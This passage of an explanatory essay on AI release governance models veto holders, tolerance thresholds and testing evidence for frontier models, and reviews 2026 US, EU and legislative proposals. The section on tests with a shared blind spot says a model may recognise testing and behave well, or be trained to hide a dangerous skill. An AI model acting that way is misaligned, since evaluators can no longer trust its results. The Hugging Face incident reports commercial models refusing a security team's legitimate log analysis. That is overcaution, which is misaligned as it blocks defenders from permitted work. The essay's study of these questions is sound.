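# Information sharing and release decisions when each party holds a veto over AI deployment

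## Who can block the release of an AI model

A company that has trained an AI model can offer it to customers through an app or a paid interface, or publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so that anyone can copy and run it. For most models, the company alone decides whether to release them, and few others care. Frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, get more attention because the skills that make them useful to a programmer or a biologist could also help someone break into a power company's network or make a pathogen. Outside evaluators test many of these models before release, and governments increasingly want a say in the decision.

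Better evidence about a model's risks may not lead to a better decision about releasing it, because that depends on who can act on the evidence. If a test result alarms an evaluator who cannot stop the release, but does not alarm the developer, it will not change the decision.

A *veto holder* is a party whose consent is required for a proposed change, such as releasing a new AI model or withdrawing one already in use. The *status quo* is whatever continues if the parties do not agree, so a new model stays unreleased and a model already in use stays deployed.

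### One developer, one evaluator, one regulator

Suppose a company that wants to release a model, an outside laboratory that tests it, and a government agency all estimate a 20% chance that releasing it would lead to serious harm. They can still disagree about whether to release it, because they differ in how much risk they will accept.

A party's *tolerance* is the highest probability of danger at which it still prefers release. If a party gains B from the release of a safe model and loses L from the release of a dangerous one, it prefers release at a probability p of danger as long as (1 − p)B is at least pL, so its tolerance is B/(B + L). If the developer's tolerance is 30%, the evaluator's 10% and the regulator's 5%, then the developer counts a disaster as a little over twice as bad as a successful release is good, the evaluator nine times and the regulator nineteen times. These numbers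 are invented, but their order seems plausible because the developer receives the revenue from a release, while the regulator gets much of the blame for a disaster.

Under a *unanimity rule*, the model is released only if every party consents. At a belief of 20%, the developer consents but the other two refuse, so the model is not released. All three would consent only at a belief of 5% or lower. The regulator is the *binding party*, the veto holder hardest to satisfy, so its consent decides the outcome.

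If any one of the three parties can release the model on its own, the model is released at the same 20%, because the developer wants to release it and neither of the others can prevent that. The most permissive party now decides, so the threshold rises from 5% to 30% even though nobody has learned anything new.

The two rules are also vulnerable to opposite mistakes. Suppose each of the three parties has a one in ten chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, and they err independently. If any one of them can release the model, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. If all three must consent, the chance of release falls to 0.1%. But requiring unanimous consent also makes it more likely that a safe model is blocked. If each party has a one in ten chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, at least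 one will block it about 27% of the time.

The status quo matters as much as the rule. If the same model is already deployed and all three must agree to withdraw it, it keeps running at 20% because the developer prefers to keep it. Above 30%, all three would withdraw it. At 5% or below, all three would release it if it were not yet deployed. The range of beliefs between 5% and 30% is the *gridlock interval*, within which a deployed model stays deployed and an unreleased model stays unreleased. Two identical models with identical test results can therefore have different outcomes because one was released earlier.

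So far, all parties have had the same evidence. Evidence is *private* while only one party has it, and *shared* once all parties have it and know that the others do. Suppose an internal test lowers the developer's risk estimate from 20% to 4%. The regulator, still at 20%, continues to block a model that it would accept if it saw and believed the result. When release requires unanimous approval, a party with favorable private evidence has to convince the others, while a party with unfavorable private evidence can block release without explaining why. If any party can release the model alone, a party with favorable evidence can do so without convincing anyone, while a party with unfavorable evidence has to persuade all the others not to release it.

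Real releases often mix the two rules. Several parties may have to consent before one company releases a model, but any other company that can build a similar one can release its own. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said American frontier developers "are rarely more than a few months apart" when he defended a six-week delay at his company (*‘Beyond our control’*, The Business Times, 2026). A veto over one company's model may therefore delay the release of a similar model by only a few months, unless the veto also covers the company's rivals.

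### Finding the real veto holders

Identifying who can veto a release means establishing what each interested body can stop, when it can do so, and what happens if it stays silent. People tend to overlook the effect of silence. Under a licensing system, a silent regulator blocks the release because the developer cannot go ahead without a licence. If the regulator only has a power to object, its silence lets the release proceed. Both arrangements look like a veto on paper, but an agency with six staff and a backlog will hold up releases under a licensing system and fail to stop them if it has to object in time.

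Powers also differ in kind. A *formal* power rests on law or on the developer's control of its own property. A body with *informal* power cannot forbid a release, but it can put pressure on the developer by withholding contracts, access or goodwill. An *advisory* body can only report what it found. In practice, a body with informal power belongs on the list if the developer would not release over its objection, even if no law gives it the power to block.

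*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a paper on military uses of AI research, draws a similar distinction between authority and advice. It defines an institutional veto as formal authority to halt the use or distribution of research when a credible risk emerges, and calls for predefined triggers and an appeal procedure. Without that authority, it argues, an institution can document its concerns, treat the paperwork as fulfilling its responsibility and carry on. This argument is persuasive, but the paper's toy model adds little to it. With the default settings and six people sharing responsibility, the model puts enforceability at about 13%. Adding a veto raises this to 100% only because the paper sets it to that value.

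The table gives the position in December 2026, with the main proposals at the bottom.

| Body | Kind of power | What it can stop | At what moment | If it stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Formal | Training, internal use and release of its own model | Any time, until it publishes the weights | The model stays unreleased |
| US agencies under Executive Order 14409 | Advisory on paper; observers dispute how much pressure comes with it | Nothing by law | Up to 30 days before release to "trusted partners" | Release goes ahead |
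| European Commission | Formal | Availability on the EU market | Once the model is on the market | The model stays on the market |
| UK AI Security Institute | Advisory | Nothing | Before release, if the developer agrees | Release goes ahead |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Advisory | Nothing | Before and after release, by agreement | Release goes ahead |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Advisory | Nothing under the commitments dated so far | Once companies hire them, due by 31 December 2026 | Release goes ahead |
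| *Proposed:* agency in Anthropic's June framework | Formal, possibly through a court | Further models; in extreme cases, use of deployed ones | After one of four listed violations | Release goes ahead |
| *Proposed:* attorneys general in the Obernolte-Trahan bill | Formal, through a court | Deployment | After a private verifier's adverse finding | Release goes ahead |
| *Proposed:* government in the Senate draft | Formal, open to court challenge | Release of certain advanced models | Before release | Depends on the final text |
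| *Proposed:* government in Amodei's November outline | Formal | Training and deployment | When capabilities outrun safeguards | Depends on the final text |

The developer has an undisputed veto. It can decline to train a model or withhold a finished one, and if it runs the model on its own servers, it can cut off access later. Once the developer publishes the weights, neither it nor anyone else has a veto, because nobody can recall the copies.

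Anthropic used this power in the autumn of 2026. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company postponed the pretraining of its next advanced model (the first and largest stage of training) from November to January, to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Amodei ruled out a safety incident as the reason. A self-imposed veto is weak because its holder can drop it. According to InfoCom, Amodei argues that the public is put at risk if even one company goes back on its voluntary commitments.

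### Washington's voluntary window

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, directing a group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, to design a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps to choose these partners.

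Developers can decline to take part in the review set out in the executive order. Under section 3(c), quoted by the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm Skadden's report *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies no penalty for declining. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the gaps that follow from this voluntary approach: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, and the review might be too short to find the problem.

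On the text alone, the government is invited to examine models but has no veto over their release. Yet the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) claimed in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions* in the legal publication Lawfare, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and complained that the administration had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. By contrast, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* still described the American approach as self-regulatory at the end of September.

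These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a body without a legal veto can still have an informal one. Lawyers saw early how that might happen. Levi and colleagues warned that a company that stayed out could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cyber resources and becoming a trusted partner. Ropes & Gray expected voluntary frameworks to become a standard that everyone has to meet once most of the industry joins. The firm also noted that a developer may not know in advance whether its model crosses a classified threshold, which makes it risky to plan a release date without asking first.

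There is firmer evidence of government power outside the order. The Congressional Research Service says that the administration's "other approaches" included requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The episode involved the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer that has seen this happen to a competitor will probably take a request for delay more seriously.

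ARI's "regularly" is harder to accept. The group wants Congress to replace informal control with published federal standards, so the claim helps its case, and the claim is hard to check because the framework is unpublished. The safest reading is that the US executive had an informal veto over at least some releases by the autumn of 2026, with unclear limits. Those unclear limits make it harder for a developer to decide what to share. In the plain case, the other parties knew that the regulator's tolerance was 5%, but here the developer has to guess the government's tolerance and possibly also what the government is measuring.

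### Europe's power after release

The European Commission has a clearer legal power, but it applies at a later stage. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, the category that includes large language models. If the company does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101. Both powers took effect on 2 August 2026. A developer has duties to meet before it enters the European market, but it does not need the Commission's approval to release a model.

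The Commission can end the deployment of a released model within the EU against the developer's wishes, but it has no veto over release in the strict sense. In the basic case, where each party holds a veto, the developer could keep a deployed model running by refusing to agree to its withdrawal. The Commission's power removes that option, so the status quo protects a deployed model in fewer cases. The power may also affect the decision to release, since a company that expects a recall has a reason to delay or skip its European launch.

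### Testers and auditors

Government testing institutes often know more about a model's dangers than anyone else outside the company, but they cannot stop its release. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before deployment by agreement with their developers. Levi and colleagues consider its role more institutionalised than the one created by the American order, though both are voluntary.

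Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier developer and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

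An advisory body can also be prevented from giving advice. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a former White House staffer relays reports that much of CAISI's staff was under a stop-work order during the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model and could not communicate with other agencies. The releases did not depend on CAISI, and if the reports are right, it also had no way to object, so its silence in that period should not have been read as reassurance.

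The White House Accord on Super Intelligence adds private auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it at the end of September 2026, and members of the administration's AI task force met them on 3 December to set dates (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce how it will put internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same day to review compliance.

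None of these dated commitments lets the auditor stop a release. An auditor might still influence the decision if the developer's board takes its findings seriously, since the board can use the developer's own veto. But the company hires the auditor, which is an obvious weakness. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the AI auditors. She runs an assessment firm that sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer.

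### Proposals for a legal veto

An evaluator's power to veto a release still exists mostly in proposals, and even those tend to give someone else the final decision. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published competing plans for federal oversight. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the main difference is that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block deployment, while Anthropic's plan, which Anthropic compares to aviation safety testing, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail.

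The details of the second plan are more cautious than the comparison suggests. Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, offers the blocking power as a set of options for policymakers. The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An independent evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk report, get access to its most capable models and publish a review. A government agency could then act on any of four violations:

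- the company has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations;
- the evaluator was not qualified or not disinterested;
- the evaluator did not get enough time or access;
- the risk assessment or the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the company fixes the violation, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. One of the optional safeguards would let the agency act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. Another would require it to go to court.

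With those safeguards in place, an evaluator who finds a serious danger cannot block a model's release, and the agency cannot block it on suspicion alone. To block a model as dangerous, the agency needs a finding from the evaluator or from the developer's own assessment. The agency can also act on procedural violations, which include an evaluator's failure to publish its review, so a developer gains little from an evaluator who stays quiet.

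A bill by the members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan has a longer chain of decisions. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favour of the bill, licensed private verifiers would monitor the most powerful models and report to CAISI at least twice a year. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. Blocking a release would require all three to act, so this is close to the rule under which any single party can release. If each independently fails to act on one dangerous model in ten, about 27% of dangerous models will get through unless the developer stops them itself. Having attorneys general in several states reduces this risk, because one can act when another does not.

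ARI's *the path for federal frontier ai governance* addresses the risk that private verifiers fail. Its proposal would let the government eventually hand testing over to approved private firms, but only if the government always keeps its own authority to act.

The Senate draft of September 2026 would let the government block the release of certain advanced models that it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises reporting by Reuters, whose sources were two Senate aides, a lobbyist and a person familiar with the talks. The negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should test the models. If the developer ran the tests, the government would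 depend on the developer's evidence when deciding whether to block a release.

On 30 November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlining legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a link between the pace of development and the state of safeguards. Government agencies or licensed third parties would do the testing, by InfoCom's account, and the law could block training as well as deployment when a model's capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in its safeguards. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. Anthropic plans to try a voluntary wait of 14 days.

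A developer can use a model internally for months before anyone outside has to consent to anything, and a veto over release doesn't address the risks of that period. Moving the veto back into training does address them, but there is less to test early on, so whoever holds the veto will often have to decide on weaker evidence.

Critics argued that the outline was not cautious enough. Representative Greg Casar wants a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, which would leave no release decision to make (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of the principles but doubts that the tests and audits would constrain developers. He points out that the large developers already test their models and bring in third parties, so a duty to test adds little unless a bad result has consequences.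 He also thinks that embedded evaluators are getting less than the "employee-like access" the companies promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

The prospects for a federal power to block AI releases seemed to improve during 2026. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Three months later, senators were negotiating over a blocking power, and after large Democratic gains in the November midterms, The Business Times thought safety legislation was more likely to pass. The record in the states is less encouraging for supporters of a strong veto. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed to gain traction, while those that became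 law were modest and mostly matched existing industry practice.

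## Working out which evidence could change the decision

Real parties withhold test results and argue about what they mean, but suppose that every result is public and that the developer, the evaluator and the regulator all believe it and read it the same way. The evidence can still fail to change a decision. Simple arithmetic, done before anyone pays for a test, shows when this will happen.

### What each party would accept

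Let b be what a party gains from a safe release and h what it loses from a dangerous one, both compared with leaving the model unreleased. Gains and losses that would have happened anyway therefore don't count. The party's tolerance is b/(b + h), as before.

A party consents when the odds of danger (the chance of danger divided by the chance of safety) are no higher than b/h. Only this ratio matters, so a company with billions at stake and a small charity can have the same tolerance.

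This example uses three parties stricter than those in the earlier one. The developer's tolerance is 20%, the evaluator's 5% and the regulator's 2%, so they count a dangerous release as 4, 19 and 49 times as bad as a safe release is good. All three initially believe the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. These figures are invented, and they suit a serious but limited harm such as a wave of ransomware attacks. If "dangerous" meant that the model could help someone start a pandemic, a regulator that accepted a 2% chance would be reckless.

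At 10%, the developer wants to release and the other two refuse. The regulator is the binding party because any belief that satisfies it also satisfies the others. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) reaches the same rule in a model of consensus decisions at international bodies. In the model, proposals vary in how much they demand of the parties, and each party blocks any proposal that demands more than its limit. The lowest limit determines what can pass, however many parties oppose the proposal.

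### One test, then a second

The parties have a test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. If 100 out of 1,000 models like this one are dangerous, the test flags 80 of them, along with 45 of the 900 safe models. Of the 875 models it doesn't flag, 20 are dangerous.

After a clean result, the probability of danger is 20 in 875, or 2.3%. The developer and the evaluator now consent, but the regulator still refuses because its limit is 2%. After a flag, the probability is 80 in 125, or 64%, and all three refuse. The regulator and the evaluator were already blocking the model before the test, and the regulator refuses after either result, so the test cannot change the release decision.

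A second, independent test could change the decision. Of the 20 dangerous models that passed the first test, only 4 would also pass the second, along with about 812 of the 855 safe ones. Two clean results therefore lower the belief that the model is dangerous to 0.5%, and release goes ahead. If the second test raises a flag instead, the belief rises to 27%. If the first test raises a flag, it takes three clean results afterwards to bring the belief below 2%.

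The regulator narrowly refuses after one clean result. If the test caught 83% of dangerous models instead of 80%, a clean result would satisfy it. Reducing false alarms would not change this decision, because even if the test never flagged a safe model, a clean result would leave the regulator's belief that the model is dangerous at 2.2%.

The starting belief also matters a lot. Had the parties begun at 8% instead of 10%, one clean result would have been enough. Nobody can estimate the danger of a new model that precisely, so a release should not depend on the difference between 2.3% and 2%. When a result lands this close to the threshold, the parties need more evidence or a better argument about what their starting belief should be.

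The regulator might also consent for reasons unrelated to risk. van Elteren and Kleshnina point out that a party may let through a proposal it dislikes because blocking it would have other drawbacks, such as damaging future cooperation. If blocking makes the regulator worse off by k, it consents up to a probability of (b + k)/(b + h). In this example, a k of one seventh of b raises its limit from 2% to 2.3%, which is enough for release after a single clean result. An observer who saw only the consent could easily overlook this pressure and conclude that the test had satisfied the regulator.

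### When a test cannot change the decision

A test cannot change the decision if every possible result leaves the belief on the same side of the binding party's limit. Which party is binding depends on who holds a veto, so the same test with the same possible results may be able to change the decision under one set of veto holders but not under another.

| Whose consent release needs | At 10%, before the test | After a clean result (2.3%) | After a flag (64%) | Result that changes the decision |
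|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer only | Release | Release | Hold | Flag |
| Developer and evaluator | Hold | Release | Hold | Clean result |
| All three | Hold | Hold | Hold | Neither |

A developer that decides alone would release the model if it had no test, so the test is useful to it because a flag might stop it from releasing a dangerous model. If the benefit of a safe release is 1 and the harm of a dangerous one is 4, releasing straight away is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 to the developer. Releasing only after a clean result is worth 0.855 − 0.08, or about 0.78, so the test is worth about 0.28 to the developer.

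If all three parties hold a veto and only one test is possible, the test is worth nothing to the same developer, because no result will get the model released. If two tests are possible, the pair is worth about 0.80 to the developer, because the model would not be released without them. Strict veto holders can therefore give a developer a strong reason to test, but only if the available tests could satisfy them.

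This calculation has to cover the whole testing programme, because the first test looks worthless on its own, yet the second could not lead to release without it. For an unreleased model that the binding party is blocking, it is enough to check whether the belief would fall below the limit if every planned test came back clean. With two of these tests and a regulator whose limit is 2%, the belief would stay above the limit whenever it starts above about 31%.

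A test that cannot change this decision gives no reason to expect a release, but it may still be worth running. Engineers can learn from it what to fix, and it can give the parties a better starting point for the next model.

### Tests with the same blind spot

The 0.5% figure assumes that the second test has its usual 80% chance of catching a dangerous model that the first one missed. The chance is often lower, because the two laboratories may use the same questions, or the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave well both times.

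The table shows how quickly the second test loses its value as the two tests' misses overlap more. Only that overlap changes, and the tests' false alarms on safe models remain independent.

| Share of the first test's misses that the second test also misses | Belief after two clean results |
|---|---|
| 20% (independent tests) | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1.2% |
| 83% | 2.0% |
| 100% | 2.4% |

If the two tests' misses overlap completely, a second clean result raises the probability that the model is dangerous slightly above the 2.3% reached after the first. The second test catches no more dangerous models but wrongly rejects a few safe ones, so dangerous models make up a slightly larger share of those left.

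In this example, the regulator would still consent after a second clean result even if the second test shared much of the first one's blind spot, because it was already close to consenting. A regulator with a tolerance of 1% would need much more independence between the tests. It would consent after two independent clean results but refuse if the second test missed half of what the first one missed.

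The overlap between what the two tests miss is difficult to estimate, because testers would need examples of dangerous models that passed the first test, and they have few or none. They could create such cases by training a model to hide a dangerous skill, but a skill hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to find than one nobody knew about. Without good data, the safer choice for a second test is one that works differently from the first.

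### When the model is already in use

If the model is already deployed and withdrawing it needs everyone's consent, the developer becomes the party whose veto decides the outcome. If the developer would lose only the benefits of deployment, it refuses to withdraw the model until the belief rises above 20%.

When the model is already deployed, the flag, rather than the clean result, now changes the decision. The gridlock interval here runs from 2% to 20%, so at a belief of 10% the model keeps running. A clean result gives the developer no reason to withdraw it, but a flag raises the belief to 64%, and all three parties agree to take the model down.

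The order in which results arrive can therefore decide the outcome. Suppose the model passes two tests, the parties release it at a belief of 0.5%, and a third test then raises a flag, which increases the belief to 7.3%. The evaluator and the regulator want to withdraw the model, but the developer refuses, so it stays in use. If the same three results had arrived before release, the regulator would have blocked the model. A regulator that anticipates this has good reason to ask for more evidence before release than its tolerance alone would require, because it gives up most of its power when it consents.

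The developer's limit may also be higher after release than before, because customers will have built products that would break if the model were withdrawn. If that disruption costs the developer as much as a safe model brings in, the formula with k gives a limit of 40% instead of 20%. The problem is worse with published weights, because withdrawing the official copy leaves all the others in circulation and so prevents little of the harm.

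Allowing the regulator to order a withdrawal on its own, as the European Commission can within the EU market, could remove the gridlock. The regulator would then order a withdrawal at any belief above 2%. Release and withdrawal would have the same limit, so the order of the tests would no longer matter.

### Borrowing from the study of legislatures

Political scientists have studied similar problems in parliaments. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) compares political systems by how easily they can change policy. He called veto holders "veto players" and the set of policies that can defeat the status quo its "winset". Policy is harder to change when the winset is smaller.

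Tsebelis showed that adding a veto player cannot enlarge the winset, since any policy acceptable to four players is also acceptable to the first three. Moving the players further apart along the same line cannot enlarge it either. He also found that change is easier when a collective player, such as a party, is internally divided. That matters less for a yes-or-no release decision, where a board that votes by majority usually behaves like its middle member.

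The number of veto players can be misleading, however. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) argues that giving a veto to a player whose position lies between those of two others changes nothing, because that player is "absorbed". Its example is France, where the president's power to refuse to sign government ordinances makes no difference while the president belongs to the parliamentary majority. When François Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign, and the government had to put the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws.

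The evaluator in the running example is absorbed in the same way, because its 5% tolerance lies between the regulator's 2% and the developer's 20%. Any belief low enough for the regulator to allow release is also low enough for the evaluator, and any belief high enough for the developer to accept withdrawal is high enough for the evaluator. Adding twenty more evaluators with tolerances between 2% and 20% would not change the gridlock interval, but adding one with a tolerance of 1% would widen it.

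If all parties share the evidence, giving an evaluator a legal veto, as some have proposed, matters only when the evaluator is stricter than every other party on release or more lenient than every other party on withdrawal. If the evaluator knows something the others don't, its veto can also matter in other cases, because it lets the evaluator act on what it knows.

More vetoes do not always mean more caution, either. Tsebelis (2002) argues in *Veto Players* that governments with many veto players keep whatever deficits they are used to, high in Italy and low in Switzerland, and do not always run large ones, as is commonly claimed. Adding a veto over AI models likewise makes a dangerous model harder to release, but also harder to withdraw once it is deployed.

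The idea of a gridlock interval comes from research on the US Congress. In Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics*, the vote that matters is often the one that ends a filibuster in the Senate or overrides a presidential veto, rather than the one that gives a bill a simple majority. If policies lie on a line from left to right, an existing policy that falls between the legislators who cast those two pivotal votes is stuck, because one of them will block any move in either direction. Krehbiel (1996) concluded in *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock* that supermajority rules produce gridlock in all but extreme conditions, whether or not one party controls both Congress and the presidency. Similarly, a developer and a regulator can be stuck at 10% even when they are on excellent terms.

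The interval moves when the decision-makers change. Wikisum's *Krehbiel*, an archived set of student notes on the book, explains new presidents' often brief honeymoons this way. An election shifts the pivotal positions, a few old policies fall outside the interval, and Congress quickly changes them before gridlock returns. Similarly, if a new head of the regulator had a tolerance of 3%, every model held at a belief between 2% and 3% could be released at once, without any new evidence.

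The comparison with legislatures fails here because evidence can play a different role in release decisions. Ganghof and Schulze explain in *Institutionen und Vetospieler* that pure veto player theory assumes complete information and gives every actor a fixed ideal point, such as a party that wants a 50% tax rate when the current rate is 40%. New facts therefore have no role in the model. But the parties to a release decision may all want safe models released and dangerous ones held, and differ only in how sure they need to be that a model is safe. A test can then move them out of the gridlock interval without changing anyone's preferences.

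Legislators can also amend a bill until the last holdout accepts it, while the release decision has so far been a plain yes or no, although partial release would make it more flexible. Real bodies that work by consensus often make amendments. Van Elteren and Kleshnina compared 366 proposals made since 1991 at the Antarctic Treaty's consultative meetings, where any voting state can block a measure. The meetings immediately adopted 80% of the proposals that revised existing arrangements, but only 38% of those that would have created new ones. Revisions are probably less controversial to begin with, so the gap does not measure the effect of the rule alone. But it is consistent with the idea that, under a unanimity rule, it is easier to adjust what already exists than to start something new.

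### Rivals change the status quo

The analysis so far has assumed that the status quo stays the same while the parties argue. Tsebelis thought "default solution" was a better term than "status quo", because the world without an agreement may differ from the world before. For an AI model, it may differ mainly because someone else may release an equivalent.

Some analyses of release decisions leave out rival laboratories. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies a laboratory that chooses when attackers and defenders get its new model. Both stay at the previous generation's level of skill for as long as the laboratory withholds the model from them. This assumption makes the timing of a release easier to study, but in practice a laboratory's decision does not bind its rivals.

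*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) drops that assumption and compares publishing a model's weights with keeping the model behind a controlled service. Withholding the weights delays only those who cannot get a comparable model elsewhere. Well-resourced attackers might steal one, copy the behaviour of a hosted model or download a foreign one. Defenders such as small security teams may also find a substitute, but perhaps more slowly.

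In the model, each group finds a substitute at a random time with a constant rate λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. In Commey's baseline, this wait is just over a year for attackers (λ = 0.95) and about 1.4 years for defenders (λ = 0.70). The model discounts future benefits at a rate ρ of 0.35 a year. Even if the developer never publishes the weights, a group still gets a share λ/(λ + ρ) of the discounted benefit it would have had from immediate access, which is 73% for attackers and 67% for defenders.

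As attackers get faster at finding substitutes, withholding prevents less harm, so release looks better. Commey shows that there is at most one rate of finding substitutes, λ, at which release becomes better than control. Let θ be release's disadvantage when attackers have no substitutes, as a fraction of the total harm they would do with immediate access. Release is better when λ/(λ + ρ) exceeds θ, which happens when λ is greater than ρθ/(1 − θ). If θ is one half, for example, release is better once attackers can find a substitute in less than about 2.9 years on average. There may be no such crossover, because widespread misuse by less capable attackers can make control better at any rate, and large enough benefits can make release better even when attackers have to wait a long time.

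As a rough illustration of these shares in the running example, suppose that all the benefit of release comes from defenders and all the harm from well-resourced attackers. Because both groups would get most of the capability anyway, release adds only 33% of b and 27% of h. The regulator's tolerance then rises from 2% to about 2.5%, and a single clean result becomes enough.

That is a small change, given how much of the harm would happen anyway. The tolerance depends on the ratio of the harm a release adds to the benefit it adds, and rivals reduce both. The argument that someone else will release it anyway therefore favours release only if rivals would supply a larger share of the harm than of the benefit.

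The availability of substitutes can also count against release. Commey's model includes opportunists, people who would misuse a free model but would make little effort to find one. If they account for half of the harm and have no substitute, release adds 63% of the harm h but still only 33% of the benefit b, and the regulator's tolerance falls to about 1.1%. The differences between groups can be large in either direction. In one of Commey's cases, attackers need five years on average to find a substitute, while defenders need only eight months. Release then adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers' expected capability after one year as to the defenders'.

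Competition also affects the developer, which loses money if it holds its model back while a rival takes its customers. If that loss equalled the gain from a safe release, the developer's tolerance would double from 20% to 40%. The regulator may become stricter at the same time, so the arrival of a rival can widen the gap between their tolerances.

There is no good estimate yet of how fast substitutes arrive. Commey reports that, according to the UK AI Security Institute, the best open-weight models in July 2026 performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In the institute's 2025 tests, the gap was six to ten months. But the newer estimate relies partly on a handful of simulated networks, and a gap between release dates doesn't measure how long an attacker needs to get a model working. When the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights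 of Kimi K3 in July 2026, it recommended running the model on at least 64 specialised processors, which puts it out of reach for many of the people who could download it.

Restrictions held up a defender in at least one case. After an autonomous agent broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's security team asked commercial models to analyse the records of the attack. The models refused because their safeguards treated the records as offensive hacking material. The team did the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines. Commey does not conclude from this that publishing more weights would have prevented the attack, and one incident doesn't show how often such refusals happen.

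The model's overall result should carry less weight than its results on who gets delayed. Its parameters are illustrative, and Commey doesn't claim to have estimated them. Controlled access is the best of four policies in 18% of the 2,048 parameter combinations in the main set, but that share is 8% with narrower parameter ranges and 32% with wider ones. A regulator could therefore defend either adopting or rejecting controlled access by choosing the ranges.

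Commey's practical advice doesn't depend on those ranges. Whoever decides on a release should list the groups it would affect, estimate how soon each could get a substitute, and say in advance what would reopen the decision, such as the release of new foreign weights. When a rival releases a comparable model, the parties have to recalculate their tolerances and may have to revise the 10% they started from. Several months of heavy use by the rival's customers would test a similar model without needing approval from any of the three.

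## Predicting what each party will disclose

So far, we have assumed that every party sees every result. In practice, the developer runs most of the tests on its own models and decides which results outsiders see. We can predict whether it will disclose a particular result by comparing what happens if it does with what happens if it says nothing.

### Who holds the results

A developer has the results of its internal tests, including those on earlier versions of a model. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that regulators cannot observe a model's capabilities directly, so they act on public scores, incident reports and news coverage. It adds that outside evaluators may have a conflict of interest if the developers they assess pay them or buy other services from them.

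Evaluators have their own results, but they depend on the developer for access. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) notes that the large companies can limit an outside firm's access or do without its evaluations. The companies may also have a say in what the firm publishes. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of a project that grades AI companies on safety, describes the terms for outside tests of an Anthropic model in 2025. The evaluators could publish independently, but only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted the text.

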